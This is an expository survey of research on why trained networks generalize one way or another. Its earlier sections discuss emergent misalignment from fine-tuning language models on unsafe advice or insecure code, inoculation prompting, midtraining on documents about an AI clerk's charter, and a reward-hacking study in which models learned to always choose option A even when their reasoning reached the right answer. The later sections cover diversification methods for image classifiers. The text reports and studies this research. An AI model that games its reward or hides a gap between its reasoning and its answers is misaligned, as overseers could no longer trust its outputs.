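Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained a narrow solution and a broad one separately and compared them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the broad solution was much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights is enough to fit the data, and stable if it still fits after a small disturbance. This finding resembles the volume argument about image classifiers, in which training is more likely to produce a function if more weight settings produce it.

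Zhang and colleagues looked for a better solution by changing how the step size of gradient descent varied during training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice many times. In some runs the step size fell smoothly, with or without restarts, and in others it rose and fell in cycles. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the model with lower training loss also behaved better on unrelated questions. A large gap in behaviour within such a pair would suggest that training could reach a different solution that fits the advice at least as well without the broad harm.

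On the original 24 questions, the largest such gap was 16 or 17 points out of 100, but it shrank to about 1.5 to 4 points on sets of 200 or more. Most of the apparent advantage was therefore noise, as it was for Jordan's best copies of an image network. A run's behavior depended on how well it had fitted the bad advice. On the 320 questions of a harmfulness test, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84, so runs that fitted the advice better tended to behave worse elsewhere.

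The search was narrow. All the runs started from the same model and used the same data, and Zhang and colleagues changed the schedule but did not study the effect of the random seed. They acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that share the problem. Teney and colleagues' experiments with collages showed that failing to find variation this way is weak evidence that no alternative exists.

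An alternative does seem to exist. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models from different developers on unsafe advice in one area, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice in that area and in others. Let p_in and p_out be those two rates, and let Φ⁻¹ be the function that converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. For each pair of areas, the results fell near one line,

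Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

as image classifiers' accuracies often did for Miller and colleagues. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, the line had an R² of 0.97 across all the models and settings. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved a model along the line. These settings reduced unsafe advice elsewhere mainly by teaching less of it in the training area.

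The line depended on which layers could change during training. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. For example, if α were −1 in both cases (an invented value), a model that gave unsafe medical advice 98 per cent of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice about 62 per cent of the time if the first layers had changed, and about 40 per cent if the last layers had. The slope was lower for the last layers in all ten pairs of areas that Mukherjee and colleagues tested with unsafe advice. Flattery, however, spread almost completely to other areas whichever layers changed.

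So networks that give equally bad medical advice can differ in how far the behaviour spreads, although ordinary training does not seem to produce the narrower ones by itself. The comparison with Zhang and colleagues is inexact because Mukherjee and colleagues matched models on their rate of unsafe advice, not on training loss. The five models also do not always follow a common line. For one pair of areas, the slope was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to all but one model and used it to predict the remaining one, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery.

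### A changed prompt can change the lesson

Tan and colleagues kept the training answers the same and changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. They call this method inoculation prompting. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on mathematics questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then also answered other kinds of question in Spanish and capitals. They repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" at the start of every example, and removed that sentence for the test. This model answered in English, still often in capitals. When the sentence described capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

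The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, or unpopular tastes. The models still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed, so they had learned the narrow behaviour. Telling the model that the code often had subtle errors also worked, but a similar prompt that only mentioned writing code did not.

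Their explanation is that a model learns less from an answer to which it already assigns a high probability. An ordinary assistant would rarely write insecure code, so training on the examples changes its weights a lot. An assistant whose prompt describes it as malicious would be more likely to write such code, so the same examples change its weights less. Gradient starvation in image networks has a similar cause. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt "explains away" the apparent ill intent, so the model's general character changes less.

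In another experiment, they first trained a model to write in capitals when the system prompt called it Alice, and in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. An inoculation prompt that relied on this association worked after this training but not before it. The second-stage data were the same in both cases, so what the model learned from them depended on its earlier training.

Inoculation does not entirely remove the broad behaviour. A model inoculated against emergent misalignment could still give broadly misaligned answers if the test prompt said "You write insecure code", a sentence that had not appeared in its training. Tan and colleagues call this mysterious. The result suggests that the model had learned the broad rule to some degree but tied it to a context, much as the CoinRun agent's preference for the end wall showed only when researchers changed the game.

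In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when behaviour learned under one prompt stays limited to that prompt. They propose that a model's default persona, the character it shows without special instructions, influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that keeps the model near its default state should therefore change this persona and affect behaviour under many other prompts, while the effects of training under a prompt that puts the model in a very different state should be more limited to that prompt.

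To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, praising users who proposed correct solutions, and cheating on coding tests. They trained each behaviour separately under 15 different system prompts, which gave 120 models. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) from their default state. They defined narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Prompts that moved the activations further tended to produce narrower behaviour, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

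They then deliberately cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014 by training a model to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. When they later taught the model to praise users under that prompt and tested how often it confirmed wrong solutions, the narrowness was 5.6 points instead of 26. For cheating on tests, it was about zero instead of 18.5. The effect on goblins was much weaker, with narrowness falling from 61.9 to 51.3.

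### What a model has before fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model's state before fine-tuning predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards. They recorded the original model's activations on each question in two large test sets and measured how strongly these pointed along 150 random directions. They then fitted a linear formula that used those measurements to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be. On questions left out of the fit, the formula explained between 22 and 52 per cent of the variation in harmlessness. Its typical error was between 16 and 21 points, compared with about 24 to 26 points for always guessing the average score. Activations from the pretrained model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, predicted harmlessness about as well as those from the later version.

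A related measurement suggests why. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test questions in similar directions. The more a test question's activations had overlapped with those of the training questions before fine-tuning, the more similar its shift tended to be. At a middle layer, this overlap accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3 per cent for random directions. At the last layer, the overlap accounted for only 26 per cent.

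The prediction result is indirect evidence that earlier training determines whether a model learns the broad or the narrow rule, because it concerns which questions go wrong once a model has learned something broad. Activations also reflect what a question is about, and some topics leave more room for harmful answers, whatever the fine-tuning. The pretrained model's own scores on the same questions had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the later scores. Zhang and colleagues note that different training sets gave different patterns of failure in the same original model, so the data contribute too. The experiment has no second seed for comparison, so it can't show whether the seed or earlier training matters more. Yang and Park could make that comparison in small models, where the pretraining seed usually mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed, so the effect of earlier training can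 itself be partly due to chance.

### Same examples, different documents

The most direct test is to train models differently and then fine-tune them on identical data. In 2026, Li and colleagues reported that this can produce different values. They first trained some models on documents that connected a liking for cream cheese with affordability, and others on documents that connected it with America. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same examples of a preference for cream cheese, and the earlier documents shaped how the models generalized.

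Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried the idea at a larger scale in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Midtraining means further training on documents after pretraining and before fine-tuning. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trade runs to ships' crews. In one set of documents, the clerks follow a charter that never mentions cost. A crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has done fewer than three runs that week and holds any specialty the run needs. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, with further rules for ties. In the other set, the clerks maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

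After midtraining and some general instruction training, every model was trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the two differed. The table gives results for the largest model, which has about 110 billion parameters. Each cell shows the percentage of charter choices, then the percentage of cheapest choices. In the remaining cases, the model chose another crew or gave an answer that the scoring program could not read.

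| Earlier documents | Before the examples | After the examples | After, with 2% favouring cheapest | After, with 2% favouring charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 33 / 14 | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Unrelated text | 16 / 7 | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Profit | 19 / 30 | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

The second column of figures clearly shows an open goal. The same examples made one model follow the charter nine times out of ten and another choose the cheapest crew just as often. The examples brought out whichever goal the documents had described, without teaching either one. Before the examples, each model showed only a weak preference. The effect was also stronger in larger models. Among models with 4 billion parameters, those that had read about the charter followed it about as often as those that had read unrelated text (12 and 9 per cent). Among models with 12 billion parameters,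 the figures were 65 and 22 per cent.

The model that had read unrelated text favored the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues point out that maximizing profit is already familiar to a pretrained model, while the charter is invented. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* suggests more generally that values common in pretraining text may be easier to learn, because the model needs only a pointer to something it already represents in detail. This is still a conjecture, and simplicity bias would also predict a preference for the cheapest crew, since comparing prices is simpler than applying the charter.

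The last two columns show how easily a few examples can override the documents. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones where the clerk chose the cheaper crew against the charter cut charter choices from 90 to 13 per cent. Examples favouring the charter had a less complete effect. The model that had read about profit still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's, and it followed the charter only half as often as the model that had read unrelated text. A small share of unusual levels also changed what the CoinRun agents did. In both cases, inductive bias determined the behaviour mainly because the training data didn't distinguish between the possible goals, and a few examples that did had more effect than millions of words of background.

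Other results limit the role of earlier documents further. When Baines and colleagues replaced supervised examples with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous cases, without letting the models reason first, all the models ended up slightly favouring the cheapest crew, and the charter documents made a difference of only 8 percentage points. They ran most combinations just once. They also repeated Li and colleagues' cream cheese experiment on six models, with a stricter measure. If T is the strength of a value such as a preference for affordable things, then the extra effect of combining documents and examples is

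T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

This quantity is positive only if the documents change what the examples teach, beyond what the documents teach by themselves. It was clearly positive in six of twelve cases and marginally positive in a seventh. One model showed an effect for affordability and none for America, and another showed the reverse.

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effect of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI did not differ substantially from models trained on documents about misaligned AI. Earlier training is therefore a source of inductive bias that later training can overwrite. There is good evidence that earlier training often matters more than the random seed for some small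 models and for the ambiguous crew examples, but few of these experiments varied both.

### When the correct answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) set up an experiment in which every reward is correct. They turned 1,266 arithmetic problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the right answer at option A, so a model could earn the reward by solving the problem or by choosing A. They trained ten models from three families on these questions by reinforcement learning, then tested them on new questions with the right answer in random positions.

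Many of the models learned to choose A. The accuracy of one with 8 billion parameters fell from 82 to 31 per cent, and its share of A answers rose from 26 to 94 per cent. Another, with 1.5 billion parameters, chose A 99 per cent of the time. Some larger models kept most of their accuracy.

The training data were less neutral than Mishra and colleagues suggest. They write that solving the problems and always choosing A earn the same reward, but this is true only for a model that never makes a mistake. A model that solves 82 per cent of the problems earns more reward by always choosing A, so its training data favoured the shortcut, just as the skin classifier's data favoured relying on surgical ink. This may help explain why some of the more capable models resisted the shortcut, though capability cannot be the only reason, since the 8-billion-parameter model was also good at the problems.

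The models could often still solve the problems. In one case, a model comparing the prices of two juice boxes worked out that the difference was 2 dollars, which was option D, but answered A. A second language model, acting as judge, found such mismatches in about 66 per cent of one 3-billion-parameter model's answers. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, found them in 19 per cent.

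The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On a small set of questions about topics such as biology and logic, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A between 72 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on the random seed, compared with 24 to 32 per cent after training with shuffled answers. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers corrected some models, but with two of its three seeds, this model still chose A about 84 per cent of the time on the other subjects. A 3-billion-parameter model from another family reached 74 per cent with one seed. Mishra and colleagues found that the speed and strength of the habit varied substantially between models and between seeds.

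They also asked models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The affected 1.5-billion-parameter model chose killing 84 per cent of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. Its answer depended on the letter, but someone who had seen only the first version might have concluded that the training had given the model murderous values. Mishra and colleagues warn against reading this single prompt as evidence about values.

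### Goals or personas?

One could accept all these results and still deny that they concern goals. Mukherjee and colleagues define a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description can capture, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". A model that gives reckless advice about both medicine and home repairs fits that definition, but it need not be trying to achieve anything. Most of the tests score a single answer to a single question. The habit of choosing A is even less like a goal. Koch and colleagues would probably class it as a device, a fixed rule from input to output, although Mishra and colleagues describe their experiment as a case of goal misgeneralization. Zhang and colleagues add that the term "persona" may describe correlations in behaviour rather than a mechanism inside the network.

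One reply is that Shah and colleagues' definition of a goal does not require an inner aim, and that the clerks' choices fit it. When Baines and colleagues raised the price of the charter's crew, models trained on the charter documents and the ambiguous examples kept choosing it. Models also trained on 2 per cent opposing examples chose that crew much less often as its price rose. They behaved as if they weighed the rules against the cost, much as the software that booked Alice's flights weighed stops against price.

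The reply is only partly convincing, because assigning a crew takes a single decision. The CoinRun agent got past enemies and obstacles on its way to the wrong place, which is much stronger evidence that it was pursuing a goal. A persona could still shape what a model pursues over a longer task, but none of the experiments on insecure code, tastes or crews described here tested that.

The clerks also show that a model's stated values can be a poor guide to its choices. Baines and colleagues questioned two of the models trained on the charter documents, one fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples and the other on a set that included the 2 per cent of opposing ones. Both showed equal knowledge of the charter and claimed about equally often to put rules before profit. On the actual assignments, the first followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second 13 per cent. In a separate reinforcement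 learning experiment, a model that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word, used it to narrow down the crews, and then chose the cheapest one.

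## How do methods that train several readings and then choose one work?

Among the ships' clerks, 164 examples that separated two readings of the data were enough to change which reading the model followed. Lee and colleagues' method, Diversify and Disambiguate, uses such examples with less work. It trains one network to produce several readings of the same data, finds the cases where the readings differ, and asks a person about a few of them.

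The running example is a classifier that must tell cows from camels. In every training photograph the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand, so a rule that looks at the animal and a rule that looks at the background both fit perfectly. The two rules disagree on a photograph of a cow in a desert, so labeling it "cow" lets the method reject the background rule and keep the animal rule. An ordinary network has learned only one rule, probably the background one, so the photograph would show that its rule is wrong but wouldn't give it the other rule.

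### Training heads that differ

The method needs labelled training pictures and a pool of unlabelled pictures from the situations where the network will be used. The near-optimal set is far too large to search, but the pool makes the search manageable because two functions that give the same answers on every picture in the pool count as one.

All the readings share a network that extracts features from the picture. On top of it sit several heads, each a separate final layer that turns the features into an answer. Training minimizes

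Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ),

where fᵢ is head number i and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms. The first term is the usual classification error on the labelled pictures, which keeps every head in the near-optimal set. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pool,

L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) ),

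which measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. It is zero when they reveal nothing. The third term, KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) ), compares how often a head gives each answer on the pool with the frequencies p(y) that the developers expect, usually those in the training data.

The cows and camels example shows what the last two terms do. Suppose the pool contains equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, and one head has learned to classify by background. The table gives the penalties for four ways another head might classify the pool.

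| Other head's answer | Same answer as the background head | Mutual information | Lopsidedness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by the background too | 100% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always the opposite of the background head | 0% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always "cow" | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes by the animal | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A simple reward for disagreement would favour a head that always predicts the opposite of another head. Such a head still relies on the background, whereas Lee and colleagues wanted heads that use different features. A mutual information penalty is as high for an exact opposite as for a copy. However, it does not penalize a head that gives every unlabelled picture the same label, so the objective needs the third term.

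On a small test problem, the heads at first learned nearly the same simple function. The mutual information fell and the heads separated only after their classification error had fallen. One training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, mainly because the network also processes a batch of unlabelled images.

### Choosing a head

The next stage ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads disagree, measured as the sum of |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| over all pairs of heads. A person labels the few pictures at the top of the list, and the developers keep the head that gets the most of them right. In the cow and camel example, cows on sand and camels on grass would top the list, and one label would be enough to choose a head.

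Labelling random pictures also works, but the heads will agree on many of them, and labelling those does not help to choose a head. On pictures that pair a digit with a vehicle, one label for the picture the heads disagreed on most was enough to find the better head, while random labelling needed up to 32 labels.

Choosing needs few labels because there are few candidates. Lee and colleagues prove that, with N heads, random labels identify the best one with probability at least 1 − δ if their number is

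m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ²,

where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next. For two heads whose error rates differ by 50 percentage points, 36 labels give 95 per cent confidence. If the gap is 20 points, the formula asks for 220. The size of the network does not appear in it.

Developers can sometimes choose without any new labels. Heat maps highlighting the part of a picture that influenced each answer showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, even on a training picture where both answers were right. Someone who knows that the vehicle is the intended cue can use these maps to pick the right head.

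### Results

The main test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting photographs of land birds and water birds onto land or water backgrounds. Lee and colleagues removed every training picture in which the bird and background did not match, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They did the same to the CelebA celebrity photographs and to a language task, in which the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the language task, negation words went with contradictions. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, the combination of label and misleading feature on which the classifier does worst. Guessing would score 50 per cent, or 33 on the language task.

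| Label to predict | Feature that always matched it in training | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Diversify and Disambiguate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird | Background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| Attractive | Smile | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
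| Relation between sentences | Negation words | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

Group DRO gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest error, so it cannot do much about a group with no training examples. It also had no unlabelled pool. A fairer comparison gave the competing methods some labelled examples from the target situations. With four such labels, Diversify and Disambiguate beat two methods that used 128. One of the two added the examples to its training data, and the other used them to retrain the last layer of a finished network. Both still lacked the unlabelled pool, from which Diversify and Disambiguate learns that the kind of bird does not always match the kind of background.

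The method reached 90.4 per cent accuracy on Camelyon17, the set of lymph node tissue images on which equally accurate models had differed widely at a new hospital. The best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images reached 86.7 per cent.

Diversify and Disambiguate did badly on the ordinary version of CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour, gender is the misleading feature, and some training pictures break the pattern. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 per cent, barely better than guessing. A rival method, JTT, scored 81.1 when its developers tuned it with labels showing which group each picture belonged to. Without those labels JTT fell to 40.6, while Diversify and Disambiguate stayed at 55.0. On the ordinary version of Waterbirds, the two methods were about equal with group labels (85.6 for Diversify and Disambiguate, 86.7 for JTT), but without them Diversify and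 Disambiguate was well ahead (81.0 against 62.5). It therefore needs less information for tuning than JTT does.

The gains were also small on a naturally occurring medical problem. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a drain, because doctors have already begun treatment, and a classifier may learn to detect the drain instead. On patients without a drain, the method raised the classifier's score for ranking sick patients above healthy ones from 0.717 to 0.737, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

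### Why an ordinary ensemble falls short

Developers have long trained several copies of a network with different seeds and combined their answers. Such an ensemble may not include the intended reading. On the fully confounded Waterbirds pictures, an ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8 per cent on the worst group. Using labelled target pictures to choose one of the networks raised this only to 36.0 per cent, because neither had learned to classify the pictures by the bird.

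Networks trained from different random seeds still prefer easy features, and they tend to learn the same ones. Lee and colleagues trained networks separately on a task with three input numbers, any of which predicted the label, and all the networks used a roughly equal mix of the three. Heads trained to be independent of one another used different mixes, and some relied almost entirely on one number. On a similar task with two numbers, twenty heads restricted to straight boundaries together covered the whole range of boundaries that fitted the data.

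The members of some ensembles hardly differ. BatchEnsemble saves memory by having its members share most of their weights, and *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that on handwritten digits they almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar images, where separately trained networks did. But disagreement alone doesn't show that any member has the intended reading. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) describes an ensemble of three networks trained on digits whose colour always matched the label. On virtually all test images, the networks were fully confident and fully disagreed, and accuracy was 41 per cent. Accuracy was 95 per cent when only half the training images had colours.

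### Training separate models to disagree

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method at about the same time. Their method, D-BAT, trains separate networks one after another. The first, h₁, learns in the ordinary way and so picks up whatever its inductive bias favours. The next, h₂, minimizes its error on the labelled data plus a penalty for agreeing with h₁ on each unlabelled input:

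−log( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ),

where p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to label 0, and so on. The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that the two would give different labels if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Suppose h₁ is 99 per cent sure that an unlabelled picture shows a camel. The penalty is 2.23 if h₂ gives "camel" 90 per cent, and 0.11 if it gives "cow" 90 per cent.

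The aim comes from a worst-case argument. If some function is right both in training and after the shift, then h₁'s error after the shift is at most its greatest disagreement there with any function that fits the training data. Training h₂ to fit the training data while disagreeing with h₁ as much as possible finds a function close to that worst case, so at least one of the two should be reasonably close to the truth.

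Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case. In the training data, colour and shape both match a yes-or-no label, and h₁ has learned colour. The unlabelled data contain only combinations of colour and shape that never occurred in training, so the two features always indicate opposite labels. A network that has to disagree with h₁ on these data therefore follows shape. The proof depends on the unlabelled data showing the features in new combinations.

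The experiments support this. After training on ten classes of digits in matching colours, an ordinary network scored 12.3 per cent on digits with random colours, and the better of the two D-BAT networks scored 90.2. On the pictures of digits and vehicles, accuracy rose from 50.0 to 73.3 per cent when the unlabelled pictures resembled the test pictures, but only to 58.0 when they showed other things, such as frogs and cats. On the tissue images, ordinary training scored 80.3 per cent, while D-BAT scored 93.1 with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8 with images from a different one. On Office-Home, a collection of household objects in several visual styles, a single D-BAT network did no better than an ordinary one.

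The paper also describes a way the method can fail. If telling the unlabelled pictures apart from the training pictures is easier than learning a new feature, h₂ can copy h₁ on anything that looks like training data and contradict it on everything else. h₂ would then satisfy both parts of the objective while still relying on the background.

### Which unlabelled data each method needs

D-BAT's penalty is smallest when the networks disagree on every unlabelled picture, whereas the mutual information penalty is smallest when, for balanced yes-or-no answers, they disagree on half. Benoit and colleagues worked out the consequences of this difference in terms of the spurious ratio, the share of unlabelled examples on which the unwanted rule gives the correct answer.

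In a simple example, points lie in a square where x₁ and x₂ each run from −1 to 1, and the true label is 1 when x₁ is positive. The training points come only from the top left and bottom right quarters, so the rule "1 when x₂ is negative" fits them equally well. The first model has learned this unwanted rule, and the second must also separate the classes with a straight line through the centre. The table shows what the second model learns. For the comparison, Benoit and colleagues trained the heads of Diversify and Disambiguate one after another, as D-BAT does. The accuracies assume test points spread evenly over the square.

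| Unlabelled points | Spurious ratio | D-BAT's next rule | Diversify and Disambiguate's next rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only from the two quarters missing in training | 0 | The true rule (100%) | A diagonal halfway between the two rules (75%) |
| From all four quarters equally | 0.5 | The reverse of the unwanted rule (50%) | The true rule (100%) |

When the unlabeled points come only from the missing quarters, the true rule and the unwanted rule always give opposite answers. D-BAT rewards this disagreement, so it selects the true rule. Diversify and Disambiguate minimizes mutual information, which is at its maximum when two rules are exact opposites, so it avoids the true rule and settles on a diagonal boundary that agrees with the unwanted rule half the time. When the unlabeled points come from all four quarters, the true rule agrees with the unwanted one on half of them. The two rules are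 then independent, so Diversify and Disambiguate selects the true rule. D-BAT penalizes every agreement, and its penalty grows without limit as two confident models agree, so it favors a rule that gets every training point wrong. As the spurious ratio (the share of unlabeled points on which the two rules agree) rises from 0 to 0.5, the boundary learned by Diversify and Disambiguate turns steadily from the diagonal to the true one. At 0.25 it is still 34 degrees off.

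The same pattern appeared on the digits and vehicles, where accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points at mixtures other than each method's best one. Changing the strength of the penalty did not recover the lost accuracy. On hair colour in the celebrity photographs, with gender as a perfect shortcut in training, the differences were in the predicted direction but small. D-BAT scored 84.6 per cent at a ratio of 0 and 82.8 at 0.5, and the sequential version of Diversify and Disambiguate scored 84.8 and 86.1. Both lost about ten points or more when gender also predicted hair colour perfectly in the unlabelled photographs, because the two rules then agreed on every photograph in the pool.

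This analysis may help explain the 55 per cent on the ordinary hair-colour task. If hair colour and gender are also correlated in the unlabelled photographs, a head that correctly predicts hair colour will not be independent of one that relies on gender, and the penalty will push the first head away from the right answer. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

Developers cannot easily arrange the right mixture, because the spurious ratio compares the unwanted rule with the true one, and they are using the method because they do not know which is which. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio and mixing the two penalties accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a particular ratio. The penalty can also be faulty. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that some loss functions meant to maximize disagreement are inconsistent,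 so a model that minimizes them perfectly may not be the one that disagrees most. The paper cites D-BAT as using this kind of objective, but this does not establish whether D-BAT's own loss is inconsistent.

### Inductive bias still supplies the candidates

Benoit and colleagues proved that even a large number of heads may not include the right one. For N unlabelled examples whose correct labels are yes or no, there can be 2N − 1 functions that all fit the training data, where any two agree on at most half of the N examples and none gets more than half of them right.

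Four pictures are enough to show why. Here are eight ways to label them, with 1 for "cow" and 0 for "camel": 0000, 1111, 0101, 1010, 0011, 1100, 0110 and 1001. Any two of these labellings agree on two pictures or on none. If 0101 is the truth, the other seven are as diverse as either method could require, yet each is wrong on at least half the pictures. A neural network is flexible enough to produce any of these labellings while still fitting the training data. The twenty straight boundaries covered every possibility only because so few straight boundaries were possible.

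In practice two heads often find the right rule, so something other than the diversity penalty must be steering them. Benoit and colleagues tested whether it was inductive bias. They trained two new networks on each head's labels and measured how often the new networks agreed on fresh images. Agreement should be high if the labelling fits the networks' inductive bias. On CIFAR-10 photographs, agreement was 0.63 for labels assigned at random outside the training data, 0.81 and 0.82 for the heads found by the two methods, and 0.83 for the true labels. The penalty rules out the reading the network would otherwise learn, and gradient descent then finds another that fits the network's inductive bias. Pagliardini and colleagues had similarly said that they expect D-BAT to find a good function among the few simplest ones.

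Those natural readings were still often wrong. On Waterbirds, networks without pretraining gave labellings with agreement of about 0.9, but their worst-group accuracy was only 25 to 29 per cent. After pretraining on ImageNet, agreement was slightly lower, but worst-group accuracy rose to 59 per cent for D-BAT and 81 per cent for Diversify and Disambiguate.

A wider comparison of networks supports the same conclusion. The table gives accuracy in per cent on Office-Home and worst-group accuracy on the fully confounded Waterbirds pictures. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and ViT is a vision transformer. "Unlabelled" pretraining here means learning to reconstruct hidden parts of images.

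| Network and pretraining | Office-Home: ordinary / D-BAT / Diversify and Disambiguate | Waterbirds: ordinary / D-BAT / Diversify and Disambiguate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 10.4 / 9.5 / 7.0 | 8.6 / 15.0 / 25.0 |
| ResNet-50, labelled ImageNet | 58.3 / 58.2 / 55.9 | 30.1 / 67.7 / 70.5 |
| ViT, labelled ImageNet | 75.9 / 79.2 / 70.7 | 33.1 / 57.2 / 22.7 |
| ViT, unlabelled ImageNet | 61.2 / 61.9 / 47.9 | 11.9 / 55.5 / 38.9 |

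No network was best on both collections. Of the ten tried, the second best scored between 10 and about 20 points below the best. On Office-Home, most of that gap was already there under ordinary training, and the choice of network mattered far more than whether the researchers used diversification. On Waterbirds, diversification made a large difference, but the vision transformer that did best on Office-Home was among the worst with Diversify and Disambiguate. The rerun also scored 70.5 per cent with the same type of network that had originally scored 82.4. It used a different copy of the dataset and left out the original's random alterations to training images.

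Adding heads did not close these gaps. With the next-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT scored 57.1 per cent with both two and five models, while Diversify and Disambiguate fell from 49.4 to 48.4 per cent. Diversify and Disambiguate also got worse with as many as 64 heads. Benoit and colleagues suspect that training handles the penalty poorly when it is averaged over so many pairs of heads.

In their most direct test, they kept the training data fixed and reversed which network did better by changing the unlabelled photographs. They selected training photographs on which three rules gave the same answer: the intended rule, a rule that a simple fully connected network tends to learn, and a rule that a ResNet tends to learn. D-BAT's first model therefore depended on the type of network. When the intended rule disagreed with the fully connected network's usual rule on the unlabelled photographs,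 that network reached 89.2 per cent accuracy and the ResNet 56.7. When the intended rule disagreed with the ResNet's usual rule instead, the ResNet reached 77.0 per cent and the fully connected network 55.4.

In all these comparisons, Benoit and colleagues assumed an oracle that always picked the best candidate. Their scores are therefore the highest any choosing stage could achieve, and a real one with few labels might do worse. Choosing also cannot recover a reading that none of the heads has learned. Labels can be used to choose which of the network's readings of a goal to keep, but whether the intended goal is among them still depends on the network's architecture and pretraining.

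### Recent variants, language models and agents

Building the candidates from different kinds of model can make them disagree more, but two algorithms with different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) reports mixed results. Replacing one algorithm with another raised disagreement between two classifiers of network attacks from 13.75 to 23.07 per cent and made dangerous underestimates rarer. The same substitution on hospital readmissions lowered disagreement from 45.0 to 21.4 per cent and made underestimates more common.

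Several recent methods train heads to disagree without choosing between them. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) also minimizes mutual information between heads, but uses their disagreement to flag inputs that belong to none of the known classes. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) does something similar for satellite images. It blurs about 30 per cent of the training images and rewards the heads for disagreeing on those, so it needs no separate unlabelled pool, but this gives little evidence about which reading is right. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) keeps several readings for tasks where human annotators disagree and more than one interpretation may be valid.

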